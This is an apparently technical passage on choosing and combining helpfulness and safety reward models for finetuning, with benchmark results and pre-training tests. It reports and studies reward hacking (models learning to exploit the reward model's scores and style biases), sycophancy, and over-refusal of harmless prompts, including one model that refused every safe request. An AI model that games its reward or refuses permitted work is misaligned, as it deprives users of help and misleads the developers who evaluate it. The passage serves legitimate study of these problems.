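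If the score is the product of helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, extra helpfulness raises it more when the answer is safer. Raising $h$ by 0.5 adds 0.05 to the product if $s$ is 0.10 and 0.475 if $s$ is 0.95. A very unsafe answer therefore can't make up for its low safety score by being more helpful.

The minimum ignores the stronger score altogether. It ranks an answer with scores of 0.50 and 0.99 no higher than one with 0.50 and 0.50. A smooth version avoids such ties. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, use one to combine a model's average rewards, and the same formula works for the scores of a single answer:

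$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(w\,e^{-\gamma h} + (1-w)\,e^{-\gamma s}\Big).$$

This approaches the weighted average as $\gamma$ approaches zero and the minimum as $\gamma$ grows. With $\gamma = 10$ and equal weights, the two tied answers score 0.57 and 0.50.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

This assumes that 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety are comparable. If the helpfulness scorer used a scale from 0 to 10, A would score 9.5 and B 7.0, and equal weights would pick A. The developer would have unintentionally given helpfulness a weight of 0.91 on the original scale.

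If helpfulness and safety each have their own Bradley-Terry reward model, a gap of 1 between two answers' scores means the same odds in both models that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. But those odds measure how consistently annotators agree, and they can agree almost unanimously about a small difference in tone. A large gap in one score may therefore matter less than a small gap in the other.

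The zero point of each scale matters too, except in a weighted sum. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score for a prompt raises all the weighted sums equally, so the same answer wins. But the answer with the highest product changes from B to E, and the one with the highest minimum changes from B to C. Negative scores are also a problem for products, because two of them multiply to a positive number.

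One way to make the spreads of helpfulness and safety scores comparable is to convert each raw score to a percentile within a fixed pool of answers. But a safety score at the 80th percentile is reassuring only if most of the pool is safe. Percentiles among one prompt's own samples are worse for setting a safety threshold, because the safest of eight dangerous answers would still rank first. A threshold needs to be checked against answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

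### Answers that a weighted sum never picks

If the model had written only A, C and an answer X that scores 0.50 on both helpfulness and safety, no choice of weight would select X. Its weighted sum is always 0.50, while the better of A and C always scores at least 0.55, the value they share at $w = 0.53$. The product and the minimum would both select X, with scores of 0.25 and 0.50 respectively.

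On a plot of helpfulness against safety, X lies below the straight line joining A and C. A weighted sum can select only answers on the outer edge of the plotted set, so no choice of weights selects X. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.50 would need a safety score above 0.60 for some weights to select it.

If partial answers tend to fall below the line, a weighted sum keeps full compliance on some prompts and flat refusal on others, so the model is finetuned on few examples of anything in between.

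If a safety score of 0.50 means an even chance that the answer breaks the safety policy, the developer may well prefer the refusal to X. A safety threshold of 0.8 would leave only C, whereas selecting by the product or the minimum would put X into the training data.

### Thresholds on both scores

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) selected data for supervised finetuning using two thresholds, one for helpfulness and one for safety. One model wrote hostile prompts and a second model answered them. Meta's *Llama 2* reward models scored each answer on both qualities, and the second model trained on its own answers that passed both thresholds. The first model trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, so its attacks adapted as the second model improved.

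The helpfulness threshold filtered out bare refusals. A refusal to write a tweet insulting a city's residents scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it failed. An answer to a question about avoiding taxes passed, scoring 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. It contained a warning that tax evasion is illegal, followed by questions about legal savings to ask an accountant.

Ge and colleagues got the best results with thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. Looser thresholds admitted more answers but didn't always produce a better model, and the results changed little across the range they tried. Only B among the car-theft answers passes both thresholds.

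The finetuned model became safer, but the size of the improvement depended on the judge. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on two sets of hostile prompts, before and after four rounds of finetuning.

| Test prompts | Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' own | Reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| | People | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's | Reward model | 26.7% | 6.9% |
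| | People | 12.1% | 4.9% |

On the first set, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 85% as judged by the safety reward model and by 54% as judged by people. The same reward model had selected the training data, so part of the larger drop may come from the language model learning to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Helpfulness scores on the team's own prompts fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds.

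These results don't isolate the effect of the two thresholds. The starting model had been trained only on general instructions, with harmful examples removed, and never on hostile prompts. A random-selection run on the same prompts would have shown how much the scoring added.

#### The prompts that thresholds remove

Ge and colleagues sometimes had too few passing answers. In the first round, they added answers the model had written with a safety instruction in front of the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers per prompt at various temperatures. If more than one passed, they kept one at random.

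If one sample in five passes both thresholds, a prompt with a single sample is lost 80% of the time. With eight independent samples, the chance that none passes is

$$(1 - 0.2)^8 = 0.17,$$

so 17% of prompts contribute nothing. With 16 samples, the figure is 3%.

Real losses will usually be higher, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 35% and the other half 5%, so the average is still one in five. With eight samples per prompt, the developer loses 3% of the easier prompts and 66% of the harder ones, or 35% overall. The harder prompts then make up only 26% of the training set instead of half. Cutting the loss of harder prompts to 17% would take 35 samples per prompt.

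Helpfulness and safety often conflict on the harder prompts, so thresholds remove many of the cases that a combined score is supposed to handle. The developer could draw more samples for those prompts, add a safety instruction as Ge and colleagues did, or ask a person to write an answer. Lowering the safety threshold only for hard prompts would keep more of them, but the model would then train on riskier answers where the risk is greatest.

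Thresholds have an advantage when the scores contain errors. A random draw from the passing samples gives them all the same weight, so an answer whose score is far too high gains nothing over one that barely passed. At a pass rate of one in five, no answer can become more than five times as common as it was before filtering. Picking the safe answer with the highest helpfulness score gives up this protection against errors in the helpfulness score.

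### Llama 2's switching rule

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a rule that switches between the two reward models:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky, or } s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta's team had tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe answers. On the team's safety test set, 89% of the answers with a safety score below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, the other unsafe answers would have received their helpfulness score.

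If the car-theft question has no tag, A receives its safety score of 0.10, the others keep their helpfulness scores, and B scores highest. If the question has a tag, every response is scored on safety alone, and the bare refusal scores highest.

For untagged prompts, the rule can rank an unsafe answer above a safe one. For example, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives that score and beats a perfectly safe but useless answer, which receives its helpfulness score of 0.05. Subtracting 1 from the score of every answer below the safety threshold would prevent this.

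It is unclear whether Meta ever used this rule to select finetuning data. Meta describes the rule in its account of PPO, the reinforcement learning that the team added after the fourth version of the chat model. For rejection sampling, Meta mentions only the best reward model available at the time and gives no rule for combining two. In PPO, the team also mapped the scores back from the range 0 to 1 and standardised them. These steps don't change the ranking, so they would not have affected a best-of-n choice.

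Meta selected some finetuning data by safety score. The team had the model answer hostile prompts after an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained it on those answers with the instruction removed from the prompts. Because the instruction could make a good answer vague, they kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

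More safety training can make a model refuse more harmless prompts without lowering its average helpfulness score. In a separate finetuning experiment, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. The average helpfulness score stayed level while safety improved, but the model refused more of a set of 210 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. On ordinary prompts, false refusals remained rare, at about 0.05%.

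### Rule-based rewards

A developer can also fit the weights of a sum to examples of the desired ranking, instead of choosing them by hand. Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), did this for reinforcement learning at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted list of features:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

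Most features are the probability that a grader language model assigns to a simple statement about the answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". The desired response depends on the type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal without a lecture, a request about self-harm should get a sympathetic refusal, and a harmless request should get an answer.

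To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. For each pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,b) - R(x,a)\big).$$

If the helpfulness model scores a dangerous answer 2 points above the ideal refusal, the loss for that pair reaches zero only when the safety features score the refusal at least 3 points higher than the answer. The fit therefore puts the safety features on the helpfulness model's scale. A developer who replaces the helpfulness model would need to repeat the fit, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

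The grader has to be accurate. Mu and colleagues tested models of different sizes as graders on 518 hand-labelled answers, and accuracy was 44% for the smallest model and 94% for the largest.

Members of the research team judged answers from three models trained with PPO to prompts from XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests with alarming words. The judges didn't know which model had written which answer.

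| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Trained with human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Human safety labels removed all the unsafe answers but made the model refuse about one safe request in seven. The rules avoided most of those refusals. They scored 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only reward, barely more than the margin of error, but the difference was clearer on real conversations from a public collection. On those, Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated as safe 85.7% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 95.2% from the model trained with the rules and 98.8% from the model trained with human labels.

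Mu and colleagues also used the rules to select data for supervised finetuning. They resampled each ideal answer until a candidate passed the rule-based checks and other filters, then finetuned on the results before starting PPO. They did not test how well the model would have performed with this selection alone.

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. Developers can change the safety policy by editing the rules, without collecting new human labels. But the method suits requirements that a grader can check one at a time, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is harder to apply to qualities such as how well an essay is written.

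### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI later adopted a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe safety training used for GPT-5, in which the reinforcement-learning reward is

$$r = h \times s.$$

A serious breach of the safety policy gives $s = 0$, so the answer gets no credit for helpfulness. A minor or doubtful breach gives $s$ a value between 0 and 1. Before this stage, the model goes through supervised finetuning on sampled answers, after a judge model has filtered out the unsafe ones.

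The definition of helpfulness matters as much as the multiplication. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. A bare refusal earns little. In the car-theft example, if this definition raised the helpfulness of E's protective tips from 0.40 to 0.80, E's product would rise to 0.76, above B's 0.60.

Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply or to refuse. They trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method, and asked people to judge pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The judges rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The judges also found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

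The new model's mistakes were also milder, and judges rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. In the team's automatic tests, safety improved most on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where the new model offered safe alternatives instead of flatly refusing. But safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

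This experiment is stronger evidence for the whole approach than for multiplying the scores, because the two models differed in their finetuning examples and in the definition of a good answer as well as in the reward. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare the product with a weighted sum or a minimum of the same scores.

Multiplying the scores also falls short of the approach's stated aim of maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.5, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Only a safety score of zero rules an answer out. A developer who wants a strict limit can discard answers below a minimum safety score before multiplying, but this loses some prompts.

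### Recent methods for conflicting aims

Takakura and colleagues argue that merging several rewards can produce answers that are mediocre on all of them. In their example, an answer is a point $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward, $1 - y^2$, is highest at 0, and the other, $1 - (1-y)^2$, is highest at 1. A model trained on the equally weighted sum always answers 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both.

They propose postponing the choice of reward until a request arrives. The developer trains the model to give varied answers, then uses best-of-n with whichever reward matters for that request. For two samples, the best policy in the example spreads its answers evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-2 then averages 0.83 on whichever reward it uses.

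This suits preferences that differ between users, such as for short or detailed answers. It suits safety less well, since a developer rarely wants to choose between a helpful model and a safe one for each request. It also requires several samples per answer, which rejection-sampling finetuning is meant to avoid.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles the conflict between objectives during training, without a reward model. Each objective has its own preference pairs and DPO loss, and therefore its own gradient. The usual method adds the gradients with fixed weights, but the resulting step can improve one objective while harming the other.

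Suppose a model has two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of $(3, 0)$ and a safety gradient of $(-1, 1)$. Their equally weighted sum is $(1, 0.5)$. A small step against this sum lowers the helpfulness loss but raises the safety loss. Conflict-averse gradient descent, an existing technique, adds a correction that favours the objective the step would improve least. With a correction half as long as the weighted sum, the direction becomes about $(0.6, 0.9)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses.

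Chen and colleagues found that the correction could overshoot and favour an aim that the developer had given little weight, so they cap each aim's share of the correction at its weight. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. They also prove that any point where training converges is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. The method therefore changes how the model gets there, and perhaps which of several stationary points it reaches, but the weights still set the trade-off.

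In rejection-sampling finetuning, the conflict between helpfulness and safety arises earlier, when the scoring rule picks an answer. If a developer instead kept two sets of samples, the most helpful and the safest, and combined their gradients in this way, the sets could contain opposite answers to the same prompt. Supervised finetuning would then teach the model to give each answer part of the time.

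### Can one reward model score both?

A developer can avoid needing a rule for combining separate scores by training a single reward model on preferences about both helpfulness and safety. The best argument for this is that the right balance depends on the request. Annotators who see the whole conversation can prefer a refusal in one case and a full answer in another, whereas a weighted sum trades helpfulness against safety at the same rate in every case. People can make such overall judgements. When Yuan and colleagues asked judges which answer better balanced help and harm, they chose the safe-completion model's answer much more often.

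A single model also takes less compute to run on thousands of samples, and it avoids the need to put separate helpfulness and safety scores on a common scale. Meta's results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. Its helpfulness reward model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, matched annotators' preferences on 62.8% of the safety test pairs, compared with 64.5% for the dedicated safety model. The gap was larger on helpfulness pairs, where the safety model scored 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

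Newer evidence is less favourable. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on Anthropic's preference data, using only the helpfulness comparisons, only the harmlessness comparisons, or both. The models trained on both did not consistently match the specialised ones.

To measure what joint training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova took all the test items that at least one specialist got right and counted how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The mixed model retained broad habits well, with 96% on one set of ordinary instructions and 87% on refusals of offensive requests, but it retained only about 25% on several tests with answers that look helpful but miss the point.

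These percentages overstate the damage to helpfulness. On the 17 helpfulness tests, the helpfulness specialist averaged 51.3% accuracy and the mixed model 50.3%. Much of the apparent loss comes from trick questions that only the harmlessness specialist got right. On one such test, the harmlessness specialist scored 74%, the helpfulness specialist 23% and the mixed model 21%. The mixed model behaved much like the helpfulness specialist and didn't gain the harmlessness specialist's strengths.

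The harmlessness specialist performed poorly on its own. On XSTest, it scored the refusal higher for 99% of the requests that should be refused, but scored the answer higher for only 6% of those that should be answered. Using it as the safety score in a weighted sum would add a general preference for refusals.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were among the most active for the other. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from a specialist into the mixed model, its judgements moved towards the specialist's. This suggests that the two aims compete for the same parts of the network. Larger reward models might have enough capacity to keep them separate, but the researchers didn't test this.

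Joint training can also fail because of a small flaw in the data. When Mu and colleagues first tried to train a reward model with human safety labels, only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low. The safety data made up 1% of the training set, yet the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The chat model trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the test and scored perfectly on safety. Adding low-ranked refusals to all the harmless prompts fixed the problem.

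With separate scores, a developer could have spotted this before training, because refusals of harmless requests would have scored low on helpfulness and high on safety. A single score can't show whether an answer failed on helpfulness or on safety. Separate scores also let the developer tighten a safety limit without collecting new preference data.

The two approaches can be combined by using a single reward model to rank answers by overall quality and a separate safety score to remove those below a fixed limit. Annotators' judgments still set the balance between helpfulness and safety, and the limit only has to catch clear violations, which reward models detect far more reliably than subtle ones. When annotators called one answer significantly better, Meta's safety model matched their choice 94% of the time, compared with 55% when they saw little difference or were unsure.

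## How can one tell whether a reward model is fit to choose training data?

Benchmarks rank reward models mostly on answers that other language models wrote. In rejection-sampling finetuning, the reward model must pick the best of several answers from one particular language model, and these are often of similar quality. A benchmark can help a developer shortlist reward models, but the final choice requires testing them on that language model's answers.

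### What a benchmark score means

Most benchmarks count how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The first RewardBench, from 2024, did this for 2,985 pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Picking the best of many answers is harder than picking the better of two. Suppose a good answer outscores a bad one 90% of the time, and both kinds have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The good answer will score highest 78% of the time against three bad ones, but 53% of the time against 15.

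*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to best-of-n. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with four answers, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25% on those. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. The final score is the plain average over six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should score highest | Leading reward model's score |
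|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The one answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The one answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The one correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The one answer that declines an improper request | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The one answer that stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Every right answer above every wrong one | 81.2 |

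The last column is for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1. *PoEM* (2026) still used it as its example of a large reward model in September 2026, and reported scores of 61 to 76 for five smaller models from the same series.

Newer scores can look higher because they come from an easier version of the test. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.4% for GPT-5-chat on RewardBench 2, but with the data split into pairs. Under the normal approximation above, 93% on pairs corresponds to about 84% on sets of four, which is roughly level with the Skywork model.

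A high average does not show how well a reward model judges behaviours that the benchmark leaves out. None of the six domains tests for sycophancy, and when Africa and Mani used the same Skywork model to choose samples, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs.

The safety score also needs careful interpretation, because each item sets one refusal against three answers that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get every item right. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness specialist, which usually preferred refusals even when the request was harmless, might do very well on such a test. A developer who used this specialist to select training data would train a model that refuses too much.

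The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. A reward model that always scored "red" slightly above "green" could therefore pass this test and still make best-of-n choose "red" over "green" whenever both appeared.

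### Substance against style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors when the style changes. In one example, a correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it wrong, but one reward model scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

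The researchers had GPT-4o write right and wrong answers, then produced each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. The reward model with the best average picked the right answer in 89% of pairs when that answer had the more elaborate style, and in 75% when both answers had the same style. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model picked the right one only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In mathematics and code, accuracy on these pairs was about 30%.

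That reward model dates from 2024 and now has a successor, but the test is still useful because best-of-n selects for responses whose style misleads the scorer. *RM-Bench* also covers the gap in RewardBench 2's safety set. It includes 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming but should get a helpful answer, and 284 harmful prompts that should be refused.

Later benchmarks cover other kinds of request. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Long-form RewardBench, for answers that must be judged as whole documents, and Personalized RewardBench, for answers that should suit a particular user. It also lists RewardMATH, for studying overoptimisation in reward models for mathematics. A developer can choose the benchmark whose prompts are most like the training prompts.

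### Does a high score predict good results?

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how well it selects answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a finetuned Llama model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

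The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice of answer mattered less, and results on the different tests were no longer correlated. The benchmark may therefore predict results less well than 0.87 suggests for a developer finetuning a strong model.

They also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the model being trained. The best-of-16 and PPO scores are averages over different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

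| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, yet PPO with them raised the model's score only slightly from 54.1. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so even a difference in later training was enough to limit the gains from PPO. Reward models trained on different prompts did poorly at both selection and PPO.

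Much of the overall correlation comes from the three reward models the researchers deliberately spoiled. Across all 17 models, the benchmark score correlates at 0.92 with best-of-16 results and at 0.72 with PPO results. Without those three, the correlations are 0.66 and −0.72. The benchmark is good at identifying bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among decent ones.

Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are low, though higher than the correlations for the two benchmarks used as comparisons. *RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.55 with PPO results, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench, but this is based on only four reward models.

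### Selection or reinforcement learning?

Rejection-sampling finetuning selects its data the same way the best-of-16 experiment does. In a single round, the reward model only ranks answers from the starting model, so the 0.87 correlation is the more relevant result. That correlation doesn't measure how well the language model learns from the selected answers.

Over several rounds, rejection-sampling finetuning becomes more like PPO, and the effects of any weakness in the reward model can build up. A mismatch between reward model and policy may therefore matter little in the first round and more in later ones, though neither of Malik and colleagues' experiments tests this.

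*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test with actual training. The researchers drew 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used each of nine reward models to pick the highest-scoring ones. They paired each picked answer with a lower-ranked one and trained with DPO, whereas rejection-sampling finetuning would have trained on the picked answers alone. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes.

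The reward models were popular and did well on RewardBench, but only five of the nine models trained on their selections scored above the original. The other four scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. The best model scored 1216 points against the original's 1178, which means people would prefer it in about 55% of comparisons. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring model.

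Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to have worse results. All nine scored well on that benchmark, so the finding concerns small differences among high scores and doesn't mean that low-scoring reward models train better models.

Frick and colleagues used their results to build Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark based on human votes and on answers that a program can check. Its best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. But the study covered only nine models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers tried 12 measures across 12 domains, so some of the correlation may be due to chance. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. Training covers all kinds of prompt, so a weakness on any kind can affect the data.

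Recent work on reinforcement learning confirms that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different training results. Lai and colleagues compared two judge models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between answers. The judges' accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on the three benchmarks they used. Qwen3-8B's results kept improving when it was trained with one judge but collapsed when it was trained with the other, even though the reward rose in both cases.

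On RewardBench 2, the judge behind the collapse gave a bad reason for 37% of its correct verdicts, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. The other judge did so for 20%. A judge that relies on bullet points will choose wrongly when the reply that has them gives worse advice. The comparison covers only two judges, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, assessed their reasons.

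*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds that the ranking of judges can depend on when training stops. The policy trained with an improved judge peaked at 803 rating points, higher than the peak of the policy trained with an ordinary judge. By step 460, however, it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

### Why score gaps matter more in reinforcement learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one reason why an accurate reward model can fail in reinforcement learning. PPO and similar methods, known as policy-gradient methods, move the model in a direction that depends on how far each answer's reward lies from the average:

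$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

The reward variance for a prompt is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It is close to zero when a reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, even if it ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this lower limit by ten.

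In a test of this idea, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model was trained with several reward models, and a stronger reward model served as the standard of true quality. One reward model ranked every pair of answers in the same order as the standard but gave them similar scores. It improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ordered only about two thirds of the language model's own answers correctly. With enough training, however, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and some risked making the language model worse.

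Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. As an earlier section showed, its first training step gives each answer a weight of $nF^{n-1} - 1$, where $F$ is the share of samples that score lower. The variance of this weight is

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1},$$

which is 1.29 for $n = 4$ and 7.26 for $n = 16$, whatever the reward model. Shrinking all the score gaps by a factor of ten makes the policy gradient ten times smaller but leaves the selected answers the same. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n.

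Small gaps between scores can still cause trouble indirectly, because they can disappear when a computer rounds the scores or a judge can only give whole marks out of ten. Several answers may then tie, which makes the choice among them arbitrary. Malik and colleagues often saw such ties when language models rated answers.

### Accuracy on the model's own samples

For choosing training data, a reward model's accuracy on the relevant answers matters more than its variance. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs and tested them on two kinds of answer.

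| Training pairs | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| All from other models | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half from each source | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All from the model itself | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first reward model would score well above the last on a benchmark of other models' answers, even though it was the worst at ranking the answers that mattered. It is often easy to tell a strong model's answer from a weak one's, but several attempts by the same model tend to share a style and a level of ability, so the differences between them are subtler.

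Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, or from its close relatives. This preference can affect which answers are chosen if a developer mixes samples from several models, but it has little effect when all the candidates come from one model, because it applies to all of them.

### A test before training

A developer can test a reward model without training anything. The test requires a few hundred prompts from the planned training set and completions sampled at the planned temperature. Each prompt should have several times as many completions as the training run will use, such as 64 for a planned best-of-8.

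#### Ranking accuracy

People compare pairs of completions to the same prompt without seeing the scores, and the developer counts how often the reward model agrees with them. With 300 pairs and an agreement rate near 70%, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Some of the pairs should come from the top of the reward model's ranking, where the completions are hardest to tell apart.

If a program can check the answers, it can replace human judges. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that the model always got right or always got wrong, because no reward model could pick a better answer for them. Keeping those prompts would make reward models look more alike than they are.

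#### Score-behaviour curves

The next step is to label the completions for length, sycophancy and unsafe content, and to check how each varies with score percentile within each prompt. Finetuning on the highest-scoring completions will reinforce any behaviour that is more common among them.

The same labels predict by how much. Sort a prompt's $N$ completions from lowest to highest score. If the developer had drawn only $n$ of them, the completion in position $k$ would have won with probability

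$$\frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With four completions and $n = 2$, these probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The expected rate of a behaviour in the training data is the sum of the probabilities for the completions that show it. The same labelled pool can be used to estimate this rate for every $n$ up to $N$. Estimates for $n$ close to $N$ are noisy because they depend on only one or two completions per prompt.

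The prompts have to give each behaviour a chance to appear, so they should include messages from users who are wrong, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous. Refusals need a separate label.

Smaller changes take more labels to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 random completions and 200 selected ones, while a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,800 of each. Most developers will need a language model to do the labelling, with people checking some of the labels.

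Testing for length bias takes an extra step, because longer answers may deserve higher scores when they contain more. The developer can rewrite some completions to be shorter or longer without changing their content, as *RM-Bench* does, and see whether the scores differ.

Reading the highest-scoring completions can also reveal habits that nobody thought to label. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology, a behaviour that no standard list would have included.

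#### Quality at larger n

The developer then needs to know whether the selected answers keep improving as $n$ grows. The formula above can estimate this, with an independent judge's quality ratings in place of the behaviour labels. A rating that peaks and then falls is a sign of overoptimisation.

The range of sample sizes tested should cover all the planned rounds. Two rounds of best-of-8 can in the ideal case amount to best-of-64, so a test that stops at eight could miss a decline that appears in the second round. A pool of 64 samples per prompt gives only a noisy estimate at best-of-64, and a larger pool for some of the prompts would reduce the noise.

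A judge used to check a reward model should be independent of it, and *PoEM* shows how similar related reward models can be. A weighted combination of the five smaller Skywork models, trained on the same preference data, accounted for 87% of the variation in the large model's scores within prompts, compared with 55% for a combination of nine reward models from other groups. A smaller Skywork model would therefore tend to share the large one's errors. A judge from another developer, trained on other data, is safer, but it may still share common biases, such as a bias toward long answers.

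#### A human check

Finally, people should compare selected completions with random ones from the same pool, seeing each pair in random order and without knowing which one the reward model chose. If they prefer the selected completion in 60% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, which is good evidence that selection helps. A result near 50% means that the reward model is choosing something people don't value, and training on its choices would be unlikely to make the language model more helpful.

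A bad result on this check can outweigh good results on the others. The check takes a few hundred judgements, which is far less work than discovering the problem after a full training run.

### Who should grade the finetuned model?

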